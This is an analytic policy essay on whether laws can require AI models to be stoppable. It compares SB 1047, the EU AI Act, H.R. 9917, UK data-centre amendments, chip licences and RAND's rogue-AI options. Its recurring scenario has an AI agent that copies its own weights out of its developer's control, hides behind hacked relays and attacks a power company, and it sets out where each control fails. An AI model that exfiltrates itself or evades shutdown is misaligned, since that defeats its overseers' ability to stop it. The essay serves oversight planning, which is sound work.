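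Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the wording that lasted, which excluded derivatives outside the developer's control (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). The amendment also let developers build the shutdown into the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than into the model itself, which addressed the fear of a switch hidden in the weights.

| Version (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | The furniture maker's copy |
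|---|---|---|
| 16 April | All copies on computers held by "a person" | Included, if read literally |
| 5 June | Copies on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under a standard licence | Excluded |
| 18 June, committee proposal | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Probably excluded |
| Final text, August | Training, and the model and its derivatives where the developer controls them | Excluded |

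The committee's wording left a small gap because it applied the control condition to derivatives but not to "a covered model". An opponent could still have argued that a downloaded copy was the covered model itself, so the condition did not cover it. The final text closed this gap by applying the condition to both.

That text classed even an exact copy as a derivative. The earlier version had done the same, but it also exempted derivatives from most of the bill. The committee noticed that a developer could escape its duties by copying its model onto different machines. It closed this loophole by making developers responsible for derivatives too, but limited that responsibility to derivatives they controlled. The furniture maker's copy was a derivative from the moment of the download, but the developer no longer had to be able to stop it.

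### What the amendment gave up

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the June changes only clarified what the bill had always meant. But he wrote that open weights "cannot comply with the actual safety need", so their developers had received an exception from it. The exception also applied to reporting, so the original developer did not have to tell the state if somebody misused a downloaded copy.

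He was right that danger doesn't depend on who holds the copy. A model that can help people break into a power company is at least as dangerous on a home computer, where no team monitors its use, as it is in a data centre.

But the amendment removed an indirect ban on publishing weights. It did not sacrifice a working shutdown capability, because nobody had one. A developer required to be able to stop every copy in the world could comply only by never publishing the weights. The April text would have had that effect on any model that did not qualify for an exemption, though it contained nothing about whether California should restrict open weights. Legislators who want such a restriction should write it openly, so that people can argue about its merits.

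### The final text of SB 1047 and the five copies

The developer would have needed to be able to stop the first copy, which runs on its own servers. The bank's copy is harder to classify because the California Legislature never defined "controlled". If the developer can switch the model off through an administrator account on the bank's rented servers, it probably controls that copy. If it has only a contractual right to end the licence with 30 days' notice, a court could decide either way, although the delay makes this a weak form of shutdown.

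The 5 June version had been clearer on this point. The cloud company would have held the bank's copy as the operator of a cluster, if its cluster was large enough, and the bank had negotiated its licence. The developer would therefore have needed a way to stop that copy. Under the final text, a developer could have reduced its responsibility by giving up remote access to customers' copies, although a stop mandate should encourage developers to keep that access.

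SB 1047 would not have required anyone to be able to stop the furniture maker's copy or the software firm's. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained for one of the bill's sponsors that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and that no agency could lower that figure. The software firm spent $50,000, so it did not count as a developer, and the original developer no longer controlled the firm's copy.

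Even spending $10 million would not have made the firm a developer unless it also used 3 × 10^25 operations. On chips that perform 10^15 operations a second and cost $4 an hour, that would cost about $33 million, so a firm could have spent $20 million modifying a model and still had no shutdown duty.

The committee doubted that such high thresholds made sense. According to a leaked specification, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in the original training. A firm could therefore make a model behave quite differently, for better or worse, for a tiny fraction of the spending that would have made it responsible for those changes under SB 1047.

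For the fifth copy, the bill's useful duties applied before the escape and just after it. The developer had to have cybersecurity protections against theft, including by well-funded groups such as foreign intelligence services. It also had to report a theft or escape of the weights within 72 hours of learning of it, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. It did not have to stop the escaped copy, which it no longer controlled.

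### Why European law follows the use

The EU AI Act requires a stop control for every high-risk system, whatever model the system uses. To compare it with SB 1047, suppose all five copies rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Each system then needs a stop control, and the Act has rules for determining who must supply it.

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on one already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider's compliance assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the design requirements or alters the system's purpose.

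The software firm is clearly a provider, since it sells a ranking program under its own name. It must supply the stop control, write the documentation and take responsibility for both. It would have the same duties if it had spent $50 on fine-tuning, or nothing, because the Act's rule for high-risk systems does not depend on computing power. That rule suits this copy better than SB 1047's did, since an unfair rejection harms an applicant just as much whatever the fine-tuning cost.

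A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use also counts as a provider. If the bank or the furniture maker sets up its copy to rank applicants, it in effect has to supply its own stop control and train someone to use it. It takes on a software manufacturer's duties even if it downloaded the model for free.

The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems would not help the furniture maker, because it ends when somebody places a system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system. The exemption spares people who share software from much of the law's paperwork, but whether the program was free makes no difference to an applicant it rejects. The developer that published the weights, however, released a general-purpose model rather than a recruitment system, so Article 14 does not require it to provide a stop control for whatever others build.

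When a company takes over as provider of a system, the original provider loses that role but must still cooperate, for example by supplying information and reasonable technical access. However, it can avoid handing over documentation by clearly specifying, in a sentence in its terms of use for instance, that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The new provider may then have to work out alone how the system behaves when it stops.

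### What a duty to withdraw or recall can achieve

Article 20 applies after a high-risk system is on the market. If its provider has reason to think the system does not comply with the Act, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply, while recalling it means trying to get it back from deployers, take it out of service or disable its use.

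The effect of this depends on how the software firm delivers its program. If the firm hosts the program, it can disable it for every supermarket in minutes. If it has installed copies on the supermarkets' own machines, it can stop selling, send an update and ask customers to switch the old version off. A supermarket that ignores the request may break its own duty to suspend a risky system, but the program will keep ranking applicants until someone there acts.

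If the firm had given the program away on a public website without asking for names, it would not know whom to write to. The Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" its result, so a provider that made a serious attempt and failed could still have complied. This is fair to the provider, but a lawful recall may therefore leave many copies in use.

Article 20 works least well when the fault is in the model. If forty firms had each built a recruitment program on the same published weights, each would have to discover the fault and recall its own program, while the developer of the weights would have no duty under Article 20. The European Commission could use its separate power over general-purpose models to ask the developer to withdraw the weights, but this would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

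The Act also doesn't require a stop control under Article 14 for copies in uses that are not high-risk, such as the furniture maker's copy that buys oak or a criminal's copy that breaks into companies. Other laws may punish the criminal, but they don't provide a way to shut the copy down.

### What "stop inference" could require of a publisher

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, has no equivalent of the phrase "controlled by a developer". Its wording is closer to the April 2024 version of SB 1047 than to the final one, although its sponsors could have borrowed the wording that came out of the dispute over that bill.

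A developer that only publishes weights is probably outside the bill. The U.S. House text applies only to companies that offer the technology to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". With an interface or a hosted service, the developer keeps the model and answers requests, while a download hands the model over. Because of that difference, a court would probably find that a download page is not a "similar mechanism", though the phrase could loosely cover one.

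The revenue condition supports the same conclusion, since a company earns nothing directly from weights it gives away. It might still make money by selling support or by using the same model to improve its advertising business, and lawyers could dispute whether that income comes "from such technology". The exemption for non-commercial use would not settle the matter, because most companies that publish weights want businesses to use them.

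As a result, a developer that hosts its model has to maintain a shutdown capability, while one that publishes the weights may have no such duty, even though nobody can shut that model down. A company that disliked the bill could leave its scope by closing its hosted service and publishing the weights. Few companies would give up $2 billion a year in revenue to do so, but one with a weaker model and little revenue to lose might.

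The developer in the example does both, so the bill covers it. It would have to be able to "stop inference of a covered technology of such covered entity". This could mean any of several things:

- The developer must be able to stop the model on the servers it runs or rents. This is achievable, and a court would probably prefer it, since judges are reluctant to read a law as demanding the impossible.
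- It must be able to stop every copy of its model. No developer could do this after publishing the weights, so the duty would become a ban on publication.
- It must do whatever remains possible. It could take down the download page, end licences, and ask other websites and cloud companies to remove their copies.

The last of these might be a sensible duty, but it would not stop inference on a machine whose owner refused to cooperate.

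CISA, the agency that would write the rules, must consider how companies make model weights available when it updates the bill's definitions. This allows it to address open weights, but the bill does not say how. One Secretary of Homeland Security could exempt open weights entirely, and the next could extend the definition to anyone who publishes weights, which would prohibit open release of the largest models by regulation. Congress could avoid this by requiring shutdown capability only for copies that the company operates or controls, and by addressing publication in a separate clause.

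The bank has no duty of its own because it doesn't offer the model to third parties. Whether the developer needs a way to stop the bank's copy depends on the same ambiguity: whether the copy is still a technology "of" the developer, which owns the model but doesn't run it there. The software firm would have a duty only if it hosted its ranking program and earned $500 million a year from it.

How the law treats the fifth copy depends on who took it. An agent's theft of its own weights would count as loss of control, at least outside a test, but a human's theft of the same file would not by itself be a covered incident. SB 1047 was better here because it treated theft and escape alike. An emergency order would help little in either case, because the Secretary could make the developer shut down all the copies it runs, but the one on the foreign server would keep running.

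### The five copies compared

The table shows who would have to be able to stop each copy. The European column assumes that the copy ranks job applicants.

| Copy | SB 1047, final text | EU AI Act, Article 14 | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer | Whoever provides the ranking program | The developer |
| Bank's rented servers | The developer, if it controls the copy | The bank, if it built the program | Unclear |
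| Downloaded and unchanged | Nobody | The furniture maker | Probably nobody |
| Fine-tuned and resold | Nobody, unless the fine-tuning passes both thresholds | The software firm | The software firm, if it hosts the program and earns $500 million a year from it |
| Copied out by an agent | Nobody | Nobody whom an authority could identify | Nobody in practice |

European law covers the most copies because it places the duty on the company nearest to the use, but it requires much less of that company. The furniture maker has to be able to stop one ranking program, whereas SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to stop a model in every use at once.

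### What happens when a developer withdraws weights

Several developers have tried to take back weights after other people had copied them. The best-known case is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta gave the model's weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

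Meta asked websites to remove copies of the weights and tools for downloading them. Some did, but the torrent kept working. The complete set was about 220 gigabytes, which takes roughly half an hour to download at one gigabit per second, so people could have full copies long before a takedown notice arrived the next morning.

Stanford University researchers fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model that March for less than $600 and called the result Alpaca. They put a demonstration online but soon took it down, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. They could shut down the demonstration because they ran the server, but their training data and code remained public, and other people used them to build their own versions.

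A careless release can have the same result as a leak. In April 2024, a Microsoft team published the weights of WizardLM-2 and withdrew them about a day later because the team had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded the weights put them back online.

These withdrawals involved small groups of early users, but a popular release spreads much further. The AI Alliance reported in its statement on SB 1047 that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than a million times and uploaded over 600 derivatives to Hugging Face. Some of those downloads were surely repeats. But even if there were only 100,000 separate copies, a recall that reached 99% of them would leave 1,000 in the hands of the people least willing to cooperate.

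None of these cases tested a government order backed by heavy penalties. Such an order would probably have more effect than a request, since large websites would remove the weights and most companies would stop using them rather than risk a fine. That might be almost as good as a complete recall for a model with an ordinary fault, such as unfair treatment of job applicants, but it would be much less useful for a model that helps people attack power companies, because the attackers would ignore the order.

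Larger models are somewhat harder to keep. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of about a terabyte. Downloading it takes a little over two hours on the same connection, but running it at a useful speed requires a server with many expensive chips. This limits who can run the strongest open models on their own premises and pushes many users towards rented computers.

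### How soon open weights catch up

In December 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, though the gap may be longer or shorter for a particular ability, such as hacking. A stop mandate limited to hosted models is therefore less reassuring than it would be if open-weight models were years behind.

Even if the US government had been right in June 2026 that Fable 5's hacking ability justified taking it away from everyone, the shutdown might only have delayed the danger. If open-weight models were also three months behind in hacking, a downloadable model with similar ability would have appeared around September, and no order could have withdrawn it. The delay of about three months would have been valuable if software companies had used it to repair their products.

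The three-month gap also excludes unreleased models, such as the research model whose agents attacked Hugging Face. If a laboratory's internal models are stronger than its released ones, open-weight models are more than three months behind the internal ones. Developers control the copies of their internal models, and a stop mandate could apply to all of them if its drafters included unreleased models.

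### Restricting release beforehand

If nobody can stop a published model, the last chance to prevent harm is before publication. Besides its shutdown clause, SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including risk from its derivatives. Developers would also have had to describe how their tests accounted for changes that other people might make later. For open weights, the ban would have mattered far more than the shutdown clause.

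The argument for such a rule is that a company cannot recall weights once it has published them, whereas a company that releases a hosted model too early can withdraw it the same evening, as Anthropic did in June. It is therefore reasonable to expect more testing before a company publishes weights.

However, a developer can test only its own model and some modified versions before release, not everything that thousands of strangers might do with it. The committee's figures on fine-tuning suggest that modifying it would be cheap. A strict regulator could conclude that no powerful model is ever safe to publish, while a lenient one could approve a model that someone modifies and makes dangerous soon after release.

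Opponents of SB 1047 feared the strict outcome. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported responsible development but wrote that August that the bill needed to improve to avoid harming the open-source community. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents worried that companies such as Meta would close their models to reduce their liability, leaving nothing for startups that could not afford to train their own. The AI Alliance also argued on safety grounds that outsiders can find and repair faults in open models because they can examine the weights.

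The safety argument has some force. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to study the July 2026 attack because hosted models had refused to help. But when someone finds a fault in published weights, the developer can only issue a corrected version, and anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it.

A restriction in one country also has limited effect when strong open-weight models come from another. California could have fined an American company for publishing dangerous weights, but it would have had little power over a Chinese developer without business in the state. American companies could then have argued that their own releases made no difference. SB 1047 supported this argument, because it excluded harms that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of a malicious person who could have built a dangerous model just as easily without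 the developer's help. If an equally capable Chinese model was already available to download, an American release might add very little risk.

This reasoning is weaker for the most capable models. If a company's model is three months ahead of every open alternative, publishing it would make new capabilities openly available, so restricting that company would have a real effect, if only for three months at a time.

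### Accepting that the mandate has a limit

The other response is to explicitly limit the shutdown requirement to copies that somebody controls. The final version of SB 1047 did this. The mid-2025 draft of SB 53 had the same limit, since its proposed disclosure covered only models under a developer's control, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

Mowshowitz's criticism still applies, since a law with this limit leaves out the copies that are hardest to stop. But the limited duty would be useful, because a company may be slow to stop even the copies on its own servers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI controlled throughout, and OpenAI still needed ten days to find and stop every version.

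The duty would also have to pass to whoever takes control of a copy. If the developer gives the bank the only working switch, the law should require the bank to be able to use it, whereas SB 1047 would have made nobody responsible for that copy. Europe's rule on who becomes a provider is a useful template, and it could apply to any company that runs a sufficiently powerful model for others, whether or not it trained the model.

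These two responses are compatible, and a legislature that adopts only the second should expect some developers to notice that they can avoid the duty by publishing weights. The least restrictive rule on release would be a waiting period. A developer would host a new model for a few months, watch how people used it, and publish the weights only if nothing had happened that would have called for a shutdown. During that time the developer could still stop every copy, except any that thieves or agents had taken.

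The harm from delaying a release depends on the competition. With open models about three months behind closed ones, a mandatory three-month wait would roughly double an open developer's lag. A six-month wait might make the release commercially worthless, especially if a Chinese competitor published its weights on the first day of the wait.

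## Stopping a copy through the computers it runs on

A copy that has escaped its developer's control still needs chips, electricity and usually a network connection. Somebody owns these, even if nobody knows who started the copy. A legislature could therefore require the hardware's owner to be able to stop the copy. SB 1047 would have required this, in addition to its better-known duty on developers.

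### SB 1047's duty on cloud companies

Section 22604 of the bill's final text from the California Legislature applied to anyone operating a computing cluster. The bill defined a cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, joined by connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a cluster would need at least 100,000 chips to meet that threshold.

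This threshold was high enough to exclude some data centres that could train a covered model. A data centre with 10,000 such chips could do so in about four months, but its operator would have had no duty under this section because it was only a tenth of the minimum size for a cluster. In practice, fewer chips might have met the threshold, because chipmakers quote higher speeds for less precise arithmetic and the bill did not specify which figure to use.

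Even for a large enough cluster, the duties applied only when a customer used computing resources "sufficient to train a covered model". The operator then needed written policies and procedures to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid, how to contact it and why it wanted the machines;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- repeat these checks before each use if the customer kept returning for that much computing power;
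- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

The last item was broader than the developer's duty in one way, because it covered any model the customer ran, whoever had trained it. If a thief had rented a large part of a cluster to run stolen weights, the cloud company would have needed to be able to stop the model, even though the developer no longer could.

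However, a thief who only wants to run one copy doesn't need a large part of a cluster. Suppose an AI agent copies its own weights, and the copy needs 16 chips, which rent for $4 an hour each. Running it would cost about $1,500 a day, and the chips would take about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold for a covered model. The bill set no time limit, so one could argue that any computer is "sufficient" eventually, but a court would be unlikely to accept a reading that covered every customer.

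The cloud company would therefore have had no duty under this section to ask for the agent's false name, let alone to be able to switch off its server. It probably could have switched the server off anyway, since it owned the machine, but it would have had no legal reason to prepare to do so quickly.

The clause would have been more useful against a copy running on a very large scale. Someone who rented 20,000 chips for a year to run thousands of agents would have had enough computing power to train a covered model six times. The clause would also have helped if a developer training on a rented cluster had refused to stop, because a second company could have stopped the training.

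A better version might separate the two duties. Checking every customer's identity burdens small companies and reduces privacy, so a high threshold makes sense for that duty. The ability to stop a customer's machines costs a cloud company much less, so the law could require it for customers of any size.

The bill also didn't specify who could tell the operator to use its shutdown capability, or require the operator to consider critical infrastructure, as a developer would have had to. The penalties were small. The maximum for a first violation was $50,000, which a cluster of 100,000 chips earns in seven and a half minutes at $4 per chip per hour. The maximum was $100,000 for a later violation and $10 million in total for related violations.

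The AI Kill Switch Act places its duties on companies that offer a model to others, so a company that only rents out computers would probably have no duties under it.

### An operating licence on the chip

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed a way to stop chips without the cloud company's help. In the design set out in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the stop would work as follows:

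1. The chip's designer builds a security module, a protected component that checks the rest of the chip, into every high-performance data-centre chip.
2. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a licence key for that particular chip, which its owner has to renew periodically.
3. The module checks that the chip's software is valid and up to date and, where the rules require a licence, that the licence is current.
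4. If the issuer refuses to renew the licence, the module blocks the chip from operating once the old key expires.

How quickly this method stops a copy depends on how long each key lasts. With 30-day keys, a dangerous copy could keep running for up to 30 days after the issuer decided to stop it. One-hour keys would stop it within an hour, but then a two-hour breakdown at the issuer could switch off hospitals' computers along with everyone else's.

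CNAS was mainly trying to enforce export controls. A slow stop is good enough for that, because a smuggler's customers will not pay much for a chip that stops working after a month. A stop that slow would come too late for an AI agent breaking into a power company, because the agent can do its damage in an afternoon.

The issuer also has to know which chips to stop. Each licence is tied to a chip, and the module as described does not show whether that chip is running a purchasing agent or a hacking agent. CNAS said the system would need a way to track who owns data-centre chips, with inspections where necessary. Even a perfect register of owners would not show which of a cloud company's thousands of customers was using a particular chip at a given time.

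Much of the technology already exists. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But CNAS warned that commercial versions are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It proposed first making chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves permanent traces, and then working towards chips that resist tampering altogether. It estimated adequate security would take leading firms 18 months to four years to develop.

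A tamper-evident chip is useful only if somebody inspects it. Tamper evidence might be enough in a regulated data centre open to inspectors, but not in a warehouse hidden from the authorities.

The proposal also makes the licence issuer a target. Someone who stole its signing keys might be able to license their own chips indefinitely, and someone who disabled its servers could stop other people's chips. CNAS argued that the module could reduce one danger by forcing owners to install security updates. It also said licences need not involve secret monitoring or back doors.

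In a later publication, CNAS (2024) acknowledged that such mechanisms include "both desirable and undesirable possibilities". Its example of a desirable one was Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that protects the customer's privacy and deters theft. This is a fair answer to the claim that all such hardware is dangerous, but the comparison is limited because Apple's module mostly protects the phone's owner, while an operating licence has to work against an owner who wants to keep the chip running, so owners have good reason to trust the two differently.

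A government could use either the licence or a shutdown order against a company it disliked, but a hidden technical decision not to renew the licence would be harder to challenge than a published order. A statute could require a court to approve each refusal to renew, with a brief exception for emergencies.

Foreign buyers would have to trust that government as well. A British company that bought American chips would depend on regular permission from an American issuer. ITPro reported in September that an AI kill switch would solve only half of Britain's national security problem if companies still relied on foreign technology. A foreign licence in every chip would increase that reliance. CNAS expected buyers to benefit, because reliable controls on individual chips could replace broad export bans. That argument is stronger for a country that cannot buy the chips now than for Britain, which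 can.

The biggest practical problem is the chips that companies have already sold. CNAS suggested adding early versions of the licence to some exported chips through software updates, but these would be easier to defeat than a purpose-built module. If the world's computing power doubled every year, chips made before a licensing rule would still supply a quarter of it two years later, and the agent's copy needs only 16 of these older chips. CNAS also wanted to apply the mechanisms mainly to data-centre chips, so they would usually not cover a small model on a gaming computer.

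Axios still described the operating licence as a proposal in September 2026. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, called for export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, but not for a licence to operate. Location data could help an authority find a data centre, but somebody would still have to switch it off.

### Ordering a data centre to shut down

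A government could instead order a data centre's operators to close it. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) proposed such a power as an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs besides Sobel, including Labour and Conservative members, supported it.

The amendment says that regulations "may" give ministers the power to order a shutdown, so a government could accept the amendment and never write the regulations. If it did write them, a minister could order a shutdown only with reasonable grounds to believe that somebody or something has compromised important computer systems, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

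The amendment's wording fits a public chatbot better than an escaped copy. The AI system must be "used or deployed" by a data centre, and the amendment defines that phrase as available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. The copy that the agent made is not available to either. Read literally, the amendment would not let a minister close the data centre running the copy, even if the copy was attacking the electricity grid.

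Lord Clement-Jones's version, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), partly fixes this by also counting emergencies caused by an AI system "operating from data centres", whoever uses it. But a minister could order the shutdown of an individual AI system only if its provider had deployed it "on a substantial scale". To stop the hidden copy, the minister would have to order the whole data centre to close, although the operator could probably stop one rented server without interrupting a hospital's records system in the same building. SB 1047's clause was better here because it dealt with one customer's machines.

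Both versions are stronger on preparation. Regulations would have to require data centres to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, the operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another. Clement-Jones would extend these duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, with up to two years in prison for failing to comply.

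The safeguards need more work. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. A data centre could apply to the High Court, which could order compensation, but in Sobel's text this right applies to the powers officials use when they suspect an offence, not to the original shutdown order. An operator that obeyed at once might therefore have to rely on ordinary judicial review, while one that resisted could use the special procedure. In Clement-Jones's version the cross-references no longer match the numbering, so it is unclear which powers the right covers.

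The size of the data centre may matter too. In a February debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the government said the bill would regulate medium and large data centres that serve other companies, and very large ones that serve their owners. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them. The amendments take their definition of a data centre from the same regulations. If that definition includes the size limits, the amendments would not cover a copy in a small data centre.

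The House of Commons grouped Sobel's amendment with others for debate on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Lords version appeared on a list dated 14 August, which suggests the Commons had not added Sobel's clause to the bill.

Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in September that UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The amendment the government tabled on 19 October was about understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

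According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government's clause would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run tests, with sanctions for refusing. Smith objected that Parliament would have little time to examine the clause. Inspections might reveal that a model is dangerous or that a company cannot stop it, but inspection powers do not let the government close a data centre.

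The bill was still before Parliament in mid-November. Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a major vote was due on 24 November and that a House of Lords committee thought the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed.

### What is left when copies have spread worldwide

Closing one data centre does little if a model has copied itself to thousands of machines in dozens of countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines three ways the United States could respond. Each might have worldwide reach, and the US might be able to carry it out alone and at short notice.

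The most destructive option was to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics below. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The pulse might still fail to stop the AI, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens it tenfold and large computing facilities may be similarly shielded. The explosions might also do more damage to the power grid, which people would need for their response, than to the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

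Shutting down the internet would be less violent but also very difficult. One method is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thought this might be the easier method. But many computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI that had saved the numerical addresses might be barely affected, while people would lose access to most of the internet.

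Another method is to withdraw the routes that the largest network companies announce to one another. This would require control of nearly all of those companies at once, and many are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting everything is even less realistic because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. At best, these methods would contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

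The third option was to fight the AI with specialised AI tools. One kind would spread to the same computers and use up their processing power, while another would hunt down the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considered these tools more likely to work but highly speculative. A program that hunts the rogue AI might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too. Its main advantage would be computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

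Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. The analysis was preliminary, and Vermeer assumed an extremely capable adversary. A less capable AI that had copied itself to 50 servers would be much easier to stop.

The paper deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to them. Vermeer suggested that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would be preferable to a nuclear electromagnetic pulse if officials could identify specific targets. Ordinary local stops are more important because there may be little to fall back on if they fail.

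### What has to go right

Suppose the agent's copy, on its 16 rented chips, starts attacking a power company in Ohio. To stop it through the hardware, somebody has to find the machine, identify the company that runs it, have the authority to give that company an order, and get the order carried out before the copy moves.

Finding the machine is probably the hardest part. The power company sees traffic from an internet address, but that address may belong to a dentist's computer that the agent has hacked and is using as a relay. Investigators have to trace the connection back through each relay, with the help of whoever owns it. The cloud company may not have noticed anything, since a server running a stolen model uses about as much electricity as one running a legitimate model.

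A statute can help by requiring cloud companies to report signs of stolen models and to keep connection records, as SB 1047 would have done for their largest customers. It can't create those records for unregulated computers, such as chips that a criminal owns, because no cloud company runs them.

Identifying the culprit also affects whom governments are willing to ask for help. In a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants acted as senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Knowing who was responsible proved key to shaping the international response. If officials wrongly blamed the country hosting a server running the agents, they might hesitate to give its government the information it needed to shut the server down.

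Once investigators have the address of the data centre, finding its operator should be easy, though it may be harder at night. A public register with a telephone number that somebody always answers would be a cheap improvement. The operator must also be able to trace an internet address to a particular server, so that it can shut down that server without switching off the whole building.

Jurisdiction is more difficult. An American order can bind an American cloud company, perhaps even for its machines in Frankfurt, although German law may limit what the company can do there. It does not bind a local company in a country that refuses to cooperate. A chip licence could cover some of that company's machines because, as CNAS pointed out, a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. A treaty could cover others, but only in countries that signed it.

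An operator may have only minutes to stop an agent from copying itself to other computers. On the fast connections common in data centres, copying a terabyte of weights takes 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second and 80 seconds at a hundred. An operator who waits until morning to consult a lawyer will probably be too late. The agent may also have already left a copy elsewhere, in which case it doesn't need to transfer anything.

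The operator should therefore cut the server's network connection before shutting it down. This stops the attack and further copying within seconds, and preserves the machine's memory for investigators. The law should let the operator do this before telling the customer, because here the customer is the agent. A general duty to notify users, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would need an exception for such cases.

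| What has to happen | What a statute can supply | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds the machine | Connection records, customer checks and a duty to report suspected stolen models | Records from hacked or privately owned computers |
| Somebody reaches its operator | A register with a contact who answers at night | That every operator registers |
| An authority can order the stop | Power over domestic operators and, to some extent, their machines abroad | Obedience in a country that refuses to cooperate |
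| The operator acts before the copy moves | Permission to disconnect at once, regular drills and penalties for delay | That the copy has not already moved or left a spare |

These conditions have to hold for every copy. If there are ten copies and each stop has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of stopping all ten is about 35%. With two copies, the chance of stopping both is 81%. A developer that reports a theft within an hour, when there are probably fewer copies, therefore gives the authorities much better odds than one that takes the full 72 hours SB 1047 would have allowed.
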